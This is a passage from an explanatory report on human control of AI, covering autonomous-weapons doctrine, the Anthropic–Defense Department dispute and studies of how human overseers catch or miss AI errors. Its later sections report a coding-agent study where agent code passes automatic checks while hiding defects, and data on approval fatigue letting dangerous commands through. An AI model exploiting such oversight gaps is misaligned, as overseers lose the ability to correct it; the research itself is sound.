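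In 2018 the United States told the other CCW states that "appropriate" human judgement is a flexible standard, because the right level differs between weapons and situations, and that human judgement doesn't require manual control. A ship's defensive gun may have only a few seconds to stop a missile, so the crew exercises judgement when it decides to switch on automatic mode. On this view, a person can make the important decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon well before it fires.

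The Directive has some firmer requirements. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions from an operator. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, including some supervised defensive systems, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

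In practice this overlaps with the ICRC's limits on duration and area. But the ICRC would fix those limits in a treaty, while the Directive lets the department decide what is appropriate for its own weapons. The department can also rewrite the Directive without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and 谭 reports that the government hadn't published one by late September. The 2023 text was then still the public standard, but American diplomats in Geneva had sought to delete passages that resembled several of its provisions, which is a reason to expect a looser version.

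### Tools that only recommend

All these definitions assume a weapon that can attack by itself, but armies increasingly use AI to suggest whom or what a human should attack. The ICRC excludes such decision-support tools from its definition of autonomous weapons and deals with them separately.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* that Israel had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, alleged that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. They also alleged that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew from a sample that about one identification in ten was wrong.

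The Israeli military denied this, saying it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definition and the military's own rules. Outsiders can't check either account because the records of who reviewed what remain secret.

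If the officers are right, this was hardly control. Someone who checks only that a target is male can't tell whether he is the right man. If one identification in ten was wrong, 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes, and most of those would pass such a check. A longer review might have been possible. At 20 minutes each, 37,000 reviews would take about 12,300 hours, a month's work for around 75 analysts. Twenty minutes might still be too little time to establish who somebody is, but it is 60 times as long as the officers described.

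Under the CCW definition, a tool that only recommends targets isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person decides to attack and a person or a conventional weapon carries out the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines. This arrangement would probably fail them, because someone who doesn't know why the system chose a name can't respond to the reasons for sparing that person. Existing humanitarian law also requires a commander to do everything feasible to verify a target, however the name reached the list. Human review of targets selected by AI, the requirement that the United States and Russia reportedly removed in September, would have addressed this problem more directly than the definition does.

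The employee who has 18 seconds per job applicant is in a similar position, though with far less at stake. But under the GDPR test, a token human decision counts as the machine's, and the law on weapons has no equivalent.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Armies can also build such tools on general-purpose models, whose suppliers may want their own limits on use. Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

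In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models weren't reliable enough to run them. He did not argue that machines must never decide to kill. The department replied that it had no wish to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but it objected to letting a supplier decide.

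So both sides claimed to want much the same thing from the weapons themselves, at least for now. The department had a fair point that a democracy shouldn't leave military policy to a company's terms of service. But "any lawful purpose" excludes little when no law clearly bans autonomous weapons, and the company that trained a model is well placed to know how it fails. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department and published a clause that bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That condition may seldom apply, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, not approval of each strike.

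On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation under a separate statute while it considered the case. Together, the rulings let Anthropic keep working with other agencies but not as a defence contractor. Neither ruling settled what limits a supplier may place on the military use of its model.

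### Does a better weapon need less control?

Amodei's argument depends on how reliable the models are, so it would weaken as they improved. So would any other case for human control that rests on preventing mistakes. If a weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank one time in 20, a person who checks its choices could save many lives. If it does so one time in 100,000, the check will rarely help, and the delay may endanger the soldiers the weapon is protecting. Russia already argues in the CCW talks that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and uses this as a reason to oppose new restrictions.

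A lower average error rate doesn't make a weapon predictable. Suppose two weapons each strike the wrong object in 1 per cent of cases. If an army uses each one 1,000 times, each will make about ten mistakes. If one weapon's mistakes are independent of each other, they will probably be scattered across many attacks. The other weapon might be almost perfect until snow covers the vehicles, and then make all ten mistakes in an afternoon. A commander could plan around this weakness only if somebody knew about it. An enemy who discovered it first could exploit it, so a test on a peaceful range is a poor guide to how the weapon will perform in war.

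Machine learning adds to this problem. The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose workings nobody can understand or predict amounts to firing blind, and it is especially concerned about systems that change after an attack begins. Swarms may behave in ways that none of their individual members would. The ICRC concludes that such learning-based weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal. That conclusion is too broad if it covers every weapon that contains a neural network, since a fixed model that engineers have tested thoroughly on one type of ship may be predictable. It is more convincing for a general-purpose model that chooses how to carry out a mission.

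A limit on the number of strikes helps in either case. If the second weapon must stop after three attacks and wait for a person, it can make only three mistakes in the snow before someone can notice. The limit helps even if the commander doesn't understand the fault. By contrast, a supervisor who has watched a very reliable weapon for months may not be paying attention when the snow arrives.

The duty to review new weapons depends more directly on how a system changes. The ICRC reads the law as requiring states to carry out a new legal review when a modification alters a weapon's function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects targets. An army that replaced the model in its drones every few months could therefore need a new review each time, even if the drones' mission stayed the same. The duty's effectiveness depends on the reviewers, who work for the government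 that wants the weapon and generally don't publish their findings.

Heyns's objection about deliberation, like other arguments from dignity, doesn't depend on how accurate or predictable the weapon is. Even a machine that never killed the wrong person would kill without anyone having considered each victim's life. Critics usually reply that a bomber crew doesn't consider its victims individually either, and that people under fire would rather face the more accurate weapon.

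In principle, the argument from responsibility doesn't depend on accuracy either. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control, and that applies however accurate the weapon is. In practice, capability may still matter, because the tracing condition requires someone who understands the system, and such a person may become harder to find as systems grow more complex. A commander who is formally responsible for a weapon that nobody understands is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

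### What civilian AI can borrow

Much of the doctrine resembles ordinary safety engineering. The ICRC (2019) noted that industry standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for supervision, predictability and operating limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also extend their account to self-driving cars. A car that stays in its lane but doesn't react to a child running towards the road fails their tracking condition, even with a driver in the seat.

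The ICRC's limits would also suit a coding agent that changes a company's production software, a kind of agent Article 14 usually doesn't cover. The company could restrict the agent to one service, one hour and 20 changes, and block its access to the customer database. The agent would then have to stop until a person had looked at the results. These limits would remain useful if the company switched to a stronger model, because they restrict what the agent can damage rather than how it works. But they would make an agent that can work all night less useful.

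For the hiring agent, the tracing condition is more useful than a limit on area or time. It would require the employer to name someone who understands how the agent ranks people, knows where it tends to fail and accepts responsibility for the rejections. The employee with 18 seconds per applicant doesn't meet that condition, but the manager who chose the software and set her workload might, if the supplier explained the agent's weaknesses.

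The rules on whom a weapon may attack don't transfer to civilian AI. A tank is a legitimate target by its nature, but hiring has no equivalent, and every applicant is a person with rights. Civilian systems also rarely face an enemy trying to make them kill the wrong people, although applicants may hide instructions in their CVs and criminals may attack a coding agent. A soldier may have seconds to respond to a missile, while an employer can nearly always hold its rejection letters until the next day.

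Some forms of human control are easier to demand in civilian life. The American argument for a flexible standard of human judgement is strongest for a ship under attack, which could be sunk while its crew waits for approval, whereas an employer that lets its AI agent reject applicants without human review mostly saves on wages.

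## Do human overseers catch the mistakes of AI systems?

Having a person review an AI hiring agent's rejections protects applicants only if that person notices and corrects the agent's mistakes. Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that people can do this if they have suitable tools, training and authority. Much of the evidence is discouraging, and it shows many people ignoring good advice from machines as well as following bad advice.

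### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The experiment closest to our employer's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Forty-four per cent of the professionals had more than five years' experience, and 55 per cent often used decision-support software at work.

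The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew. They had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. The same people received a loan of 100 currency units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers rated them as hires by how many sums they did and as borrowers by how much they repaid.

The team trained two kinds of AI model on the results. The "generic" kind used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality.

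Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, earning more if a chosen applicant had performed well. One group of 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI, and 477 had advice from the generic AI. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant, with plus and minus signs beside each characteristic, so participants could see when an applicant lost marks for being a woman. The researchers also warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

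The professionals followed the two kinds of AI about equally, and did not follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The generic AI still influenced who got chosen, and Italian applicants did worse when professionals used it. Its effect on women is less certain. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women, and according to the conference paper, the generic AI turned this into discrimination against women. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a fuller report, describes a smaller change in its results section, where both kinds of AI reduced the discrimination against men and a bias against women appeared among male professionals who used the generic one.

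EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre team behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support that, but the study compared people with an AI to people without one, and did not include an AI acting alone. The professionals probably discriminated less than the generic AI would have by itself, because they largely ignored it. But they ignored the fair AI just as much, so they weren't identifying the biased system and correcting it.

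Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is more accurate. This reluctance cost the participants money. Bankers who used the generic AI chose borrowers who repaid an average of 110 units, while the borrowers the AI chose would have repaid 120. Recruiters chose people who had done 60 sums, while the people the AI chose had done 65.

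The AI's lead may be inflated, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and had no separate test set. The professionals without AI did no better than chance, which isn't surprising, because age, income and a questionnaire score are weak predictors of how fast someone can add.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Our employer has the same problem, because it can see how the people it hires turn out but not how the 390 applicants it rejected would have done.

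### One change in 172

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, explain that people in the third profile, about a third of the total, lost access to most support and had no right to appeal. Counsellors who interviewed them could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

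Counsellors knew that they could change a profile, since 49.3 per cent of them had done so at least once. But they had to justify any change in writing, whereas they didn't have to explain anything if they accepted the result. The ministry could inspect the justifications, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change.

The counsellors also had little time. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds per question, slightly less than our employee has for each job applicant.

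A low rate of changes would be fine if the software were nearly always right. But if it put one person in 20 in the wrong profile, the counsellors would have fixed only about 12 in every 100 mistakes, even if every change they made fixed one. The software offered 22 possible reasons why someone had trouble finding work, and none covered homelessness or a criminal record. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work.

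The counsellors had more influence than the 0.58 per cent suggests, because they decided which answers to tick. One ticked "too much competition" for homeless clients when she suspected their main problem was having no address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. According to GISWatch, staff also sometimes adjusted a profile to suit what the client wanted. A regulator who counted only overrides would miss most of this influence.

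The correction came from outside the job centres. After a campaign by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, Poland's human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that the law behind the profiling was unconstitutional, and the government dropped the system a year later.

### What the policies take for granted

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and compared them with evidence on how well people can do this. The evidence showed that people relied too much on algorithms but also overrode correct ones, and that neither training nor explanations had solved these problems. Green also warned that such policies help vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms cause, and proposed shifting the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions.

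The policies have remained popular. Keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US plans for government AI, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

Other research also gives reason to doubt that human overseers catch AI mistakes. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together worsened performance on decision tasks but improved it on creative ones.

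That is a demanding comparison, because a pair can fail it and still do better than the AI alone. Suppose an employee alone decides 90 per cent of applications correctly, an AI alone 80 per cent, and the two together 85 per cent. The pair does worse than the employee, but adding her as a reviewer still helps the applicants. If the AI were the more accurate of the two and the pair did worse than the AI alone, adding her would harm them.

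*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) examines several mistaken assumptions behind oversight rules. One is that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot crashed fatally after failing to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Another assumption is that a system will hand control to a person when it can't handle a situation. The system may fail to detect the problem, or may have no mechanism for handing over.

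An overseer may also lack the authority to act. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The EDPS also says that a decision can still be automated when a person makes the final choice. It wants organisations to treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This is close to the Court of Justice's reasoning about credit scores in SCHUFA, though the paper doesn't present it as an interpretation of the law.

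### Why people accept bad advice

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's recommendations, affects experts too. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested classification for each. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were susceptible.

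*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that psychologists mainly explain automation bias as a problem of attention. Tiredness, a heavy workload and a difficult task can contribute, as can the screen's design, the user's training and whether the user is held accountable for the outcome.

An agent's good record can also make careful checking seem pointless. Suppose our employee takes three minutes to check an application properly. If the agent gets one in 20 wrong, she will find about one mistake an hour. If it gets one in 100 wrong, she will need about five hours to find one. With two hours a day for reviewing, she would find about two mistakes in a working week. She could easily conclude that she was wasting her time, even though the agent was making four mistakes a day.

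Disagreeing with a system can also mean extra work and personal risk. The Polish counsellors had to write a justification when they disagreed. The EDPS adds that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, and may feel unqualified to challenge it when the data are complex or specialised. Probably nobody will find out if our employee accepts a bad rejection, but her manager will know if she rescues an applicant who then performs badly.

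Automation bias is hard to identify just from how often people follow a tool. The EDPS cites police in Durham, England, as a classic case. From 2017, they used a tool called HART to estimate whether suspects would reoffend, and officers frequently followed it, though they made the final decision. But officers would also often follow a tool that was usually right. The mammogram study is better evidence because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong.

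The systems in these studies produced a grade, a profile or a category. An agent built on a language model can also write a paragraph explaining why it rejected someone. At 240 words a minute, our employee can read about 72 words in 18 seconds, which is enough for the agent's explanation but not for the CV. She can therefore judge whether the reasons sound sensible, but she can't check whether they are true. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a minus sign next to "female" made the bias obvious, whereas a fluent paragraph about an applicant's fit with the team could hide it.

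### Overriding good advice

Reviewers who intervene too readily can make the results worse. Suppose the agent gets 380 of the day's 400 applications right and 20 wrong. The employee corrects 14 of the 20 mistakes, but she also wrongly changes one in ten of the correct results, which adds 38 new mistakes. With the 6 she missed, the total rises from 20 to 44.

How much this matters depends on what an override does. If it only sends an applicant to a recruiter for a second look, the 38 unnecessary referrals take less than two hours of the recruiter's time, at three minutes each. A doctor who overrides a correct insulin dose could endanger the patient.

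Article 14 mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this could reflect a choice to put human autonomy first, even if that allows some human error. They warn that it may also encourage providers to design systems that make people too sceptical of the AI. An employer would then pay for the unnecessary corrections, and some of the people affected could lose out. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, algorithm aversion was the more visible problem, and a warning about automation bias would not have corrected it.

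The EDPS's example of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that the two problems can be hard to tell apart. Automatic software called MCAS sometimes pushed the plane's nose down unexpectedly, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS attributes the crashes partly to overreliance on automation. However, it also describes pilots who distrusted the software but struggled to override it. They had limited training and little information about how it worked, so telling them to be more sceptical wouldn't have helped much.

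### Which remedies work?

Explanations and warnings didn't stop professionals from relying on the generic AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Its users could see how each characteristic affected the grade and knew that the AI might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. The experiment can't show that explanations and warnings have no effect, because every AI user saw the explanations and every user of the generic AI saw the warning. Without them, users might have relied on the generic AI more.

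Changing the AI itself had a clearer effect. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues report that gender discrimination disappeared when professionals used the fair AI. But participants' own preferences still influenced their choices. The change also reduced the AI's accuracy, which fell from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent in the banking task.

The EDPS recommends showing reviewers a confidence score for each result and designing the screen to encourage critical thinking. The scores could help our employee decide where to spend her two hours. But they would direct her away from mistakes with high scores, and the EDPS warns that systems often can't assess their own limits.

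Employers can also make it easier to disagree with the agent. The Polish job centres asked for written reasons only when a counsellor changed the result. Our employer could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the employee agreed with the agent, so that disagreeing wouldn't mean more paperwork.

The employee could also judge some applications before seeing the agent's ranking, so that it couldn't influence her. At three minutes each, she could judge 40 randomly chosen applications in two hours. If the agent got 5 per cent wrong, her sample would contain about two of that day's 20 mistakes, so this wouldn't protect most of the applicants it misjudged. But over 20 working days she would make 800 independent judgements, including about 40 on applications the agent had got wrong. That could be enough to reveal a pattern, such as the agent marking down career breaks.

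A forced-error test like AESIA's should count how often the overseer changes correct results, as well as how many planted mistakes she catches. Otherwise, an overseer who rejected everything the AI agent produced would get a perfect score.

### Is awareness enough?

The AI Act requires much less than this, only that providers enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first time EU law has explicitly named a cognitive bias, and the legislative history doesn't explain why the Act names no others. They see a considerable risk that providers will just tell users the bias exists.

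They argue that this shouldn't be enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. Providers would have to take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. This is the better reading, since a notice that changed nobody's behaviour would do little to make oversight effective. But providers could reasonably argue that the word "aware" requires less of them.

The law is also unclear about who has to prevent automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the employer controls the workload, the choice of reviewer and the working conditions. Article 14 places the duty only on the provider, and Article 26 doesn't mention it among the employer's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles together can support a duty on employers as well. Until a court agrees, the two sides can dispute whether the employer's staffing or the provider's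 software is to blame.

The duty does not apply to systems that qualify for the Act's exemption for minor tasks. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may over-rely on such a system even if the provider intended it only to support them. They suggest requiring providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

Proving that automation bias occurred is harder still. A single bad decision is rarely enough, because a careful reviewer could have made the same mistake. Recreating the conditions in an experiment would usually be too expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or look for signs of inattention in how long each decision took. For example, 400 approvals at two seconds each would be strong evidence that nobody was reading the applications.

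Proof also requires some idea of what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that considers its hiring system fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But the gap is only one person, so the overseer may reasonably consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's threshold.

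Larger numbers make it easier to distinguish a real difference from luck. If the employer's agent kept 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women in one day, the rates would be the same as in the small example. But if men and women had equal chances, a gap that large would occur on only about one day in 28. The employee would have good reason to investigate, but she couldn't tell from the figures alone whether the agent was discriminating or the men happened to be better qualified that day.

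Planting errors avoids some of these difficulties because the tester already knows the correct answer and can repeat the test many times. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. If the final European standard keeps the draft's tests for automation bias, providers may have to do more than warn people about that bias.

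### Would trained staff do better?

Defenders of oversight can argue that experiments understate what trained staff with real authority can do. The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment guessed how many sums a stranger had done. They couldn't read a CV, call a referee or ask a colleague, and only a few euros were at stake. Participants criticised the choice of characteristics and the format of the AI's advice, though they found the set-up relevant to real life.

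Reviewers sometimes catch mistakes in practice. Green cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that scores the risk to children. Michigan's reviewers also seem to have stopped some of the MIDAS system's false fraud accusations.

But the Polish counsellors also had real clients and formal authority, and they almost never changed a result. Experiments can also overstate how well reviewers perform. People may concentrate harder when they know researchers are studying them. The Joint Research Centre's participants made 12 choices each, without hundreds of clients waiting or a ministry checking their overrides.

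The defence is right that people can catch an AI's mistakes, but formal authority doesn't ensure that they will. The Polish counsellors met their clients face to face, so they could learn things the software had no data on. But they had only a few minutes to do so, and acting on what they learned meant extra work. EDPS (2026), in its checklist for organisations, likewise emphasises that oversight's effectiveness depends significantly on its design and how it works in practice.

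If our employee catches most planted errors while spending 18 seconds on each applicant, and leaves the correct results unchanged, the evidence about recruiters in Italy and Germany is no reason to doubt her.

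## What happens to oversight when the system outperforms the overseer?

A reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre AI system can worsen those of a very good one without doing her job any differently. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. The overseer corrects a share *d* of those errors, but she also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct results. The errors that remain are the ones she missed plus the ones she added:

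final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Say our employee corrects half of the hiring agent's errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct results. If the agent gets 10 per cent of the day's 400 applications wrong, it makes 40 mistakes. She corrects 20 and adds 18, so the error rate falls slightly, from 10 to 9.5 per cent. A better agent that gets 1 per cent wrong makes four mistakes. She corrects two and adds about 20, so the error rate rises from 1 to about 5.5 per cent.

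Her review breaks even, correcting as many errors as it adds, when *e* = *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 9.1 per cent here. She could lower that threshold by overriding more carefully. If the agent erred 1 per cent of the time, she could wrongly override no more than about one correct result in 200 without adding more errors than she corrects. Each time the agent's error rate halves, that limit roughly halves too.

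Some mistakes are often worse than others, which this count leaves out. At a 1 per cent error rate, the employee wrongly overrides about ten correct results for every error she corrects, so her review is worthwhile only if a missed error does more harm than about ten wrongful overrides. At 0.1 per cent, the ratio is about 100 to one. Review could still be worthwhile at that rate for a coding agent, if a wrongful override delays a harmless command by a minute and a missed error deletes the customer database.

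### What the formula leaves out

Human review can start to make results worse even if a system's error rate stays the same, because better systems are given harder work. An employer that trusts its agent with applications for junior posts may soon use it to choose managers. The agent's error rate could stay at 10 per cent while its errors became more serious and harder to spot. If the employee reviewing its decisions then caught only one error in five and still wrongly overrode 5 per cent of correct results, her review would raise the error rate from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

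The formula also leaves out the information a person can gather, for example by examining a patient, and the damage she can prevent by stopping a system whose mistakes come in clusters. It covers only one purpose of oversight, catching errors.

### When the AI is better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

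In one set of experiments in the review, an AI that classified pictures of birds was right 73 per cent of the time and people were right 81 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. Another AI, which looked for fake hotel reviews, was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people managed only 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. The two AIs were equally accurate, so the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

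In more than 95 per cent of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision, which is the arrangement most oversight laws are written for. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. That is a reason to expect less from the confidence scores that the EDPS recommends.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update, covers many more experiments, including ones on generative AI. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. That second gap was 0.23 in the earlier review, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't establish that the gap has grown.

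Medicine provides some of the clearest recent cases of systems that outperform their users. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

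Later trials found that AI helped doctors more. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians were right 85 per cent of the time when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent for those who used ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly higher than the scores of the clinicians who worked with it.

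Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors difficult kidney cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for doctors with AI. GPT-5, by now an older model, reached 77.1 per cent alone. The doctors with AI did worse than GPT-5 mostly because they rejected good advice. In 178 cases a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of these answers. A wrong suggestion spoiled only one of 69 answers that had been right at first.

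So the AI helped the doctors a great deal, but the doctors had the final word and would have made GPT-5's diagnoses worse. Bentegeac and colleagues warn against concluding that AI should replace doctors, because someone had already organised the information in these cases around a single diagnosis. With a real patient, a doctor has to work out what to ask and which tests to order.

People can improve on a system that outperforms them if they make different mistakes from it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone for this reason. But those groups combined several opinions, whereas Article 14 gives an overseer the power to override the system, with nobody else's judgement to offset a bad override.

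### Looking for something rare

Our employee would probably catch a smaller share of the agent's errors as they became rarer, though the formula fixed that share at half. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students had practised with feedback and knew what share of the images were cancerous. When that share was 10 per cent, they missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells.

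If nine cells in ten are healthy, "healthy" is the better guess for an unclear cell. But guessing this way is a bad policy when a missed cancer matters far more than a false alarm.

More reviewers didn't help because the researchers took a majority vote. If each reviewer has less than an even chance of spotting a cancerous cell, most of a group will usually miss it. Letting any single reviewer flag a cell would catch more cancerous cells but also produce more false alarms. If three reviewers each missed 51.1 per cent of cancerous cells and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss the same cell only 13 per cent of the time. But their mistakes are probably related, because the rarity of cancerous cells affects all of them in the same way.

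False alarms also became less common as cancerous cells became rarer. In the formula, both *d* and *f* should therefore fall as the system improves. Suppose the agent errs 1 per cent of the time, and the employee catches a quarter of its errors and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of its correct results. The final error rate would be 1.74 per cent, which is much lower than 5.45 per cent but higher than the 1 per cent without review.

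Practice on a different mix of cases can reduce the misses. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, 20 per cent of which were cancerous. Participants who got feedback on a set of images in which half were cancerous missed fewer cancers in the rest of their work. An employer could likewise give its reviewer regular practice on old applications, half of which the agent had misjudged. She would probably also become more willing to override correct results, so this suits jobs where a miss is much worse than a mistaken override.

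Errors that look like success are even harder to catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

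Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on the others.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may be partly due to chance. If it is roughly right, people overseeing an agent that fails once a month will be inattentive most of the time. A good agent also leaves defects in far fewer than a third of its tasks, the rate in the experiment,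 so people may detect a smaller share of them in everyday use.

A clearer display may not make overseers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that showed what a task required and what the agent had assumed. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

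### Approving commands all day

Coding agents also ask for permission, sometimes hundreds of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests are routine, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers that replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

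The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people may do better when their own data is at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. But the decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

People seem to pay more attention when there is something worth deciding. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This suggests that one question about a plan gets more thought than 50 about individual commands, though it doesn't measure errors caught, because a user may reject a plan after changing her mind.

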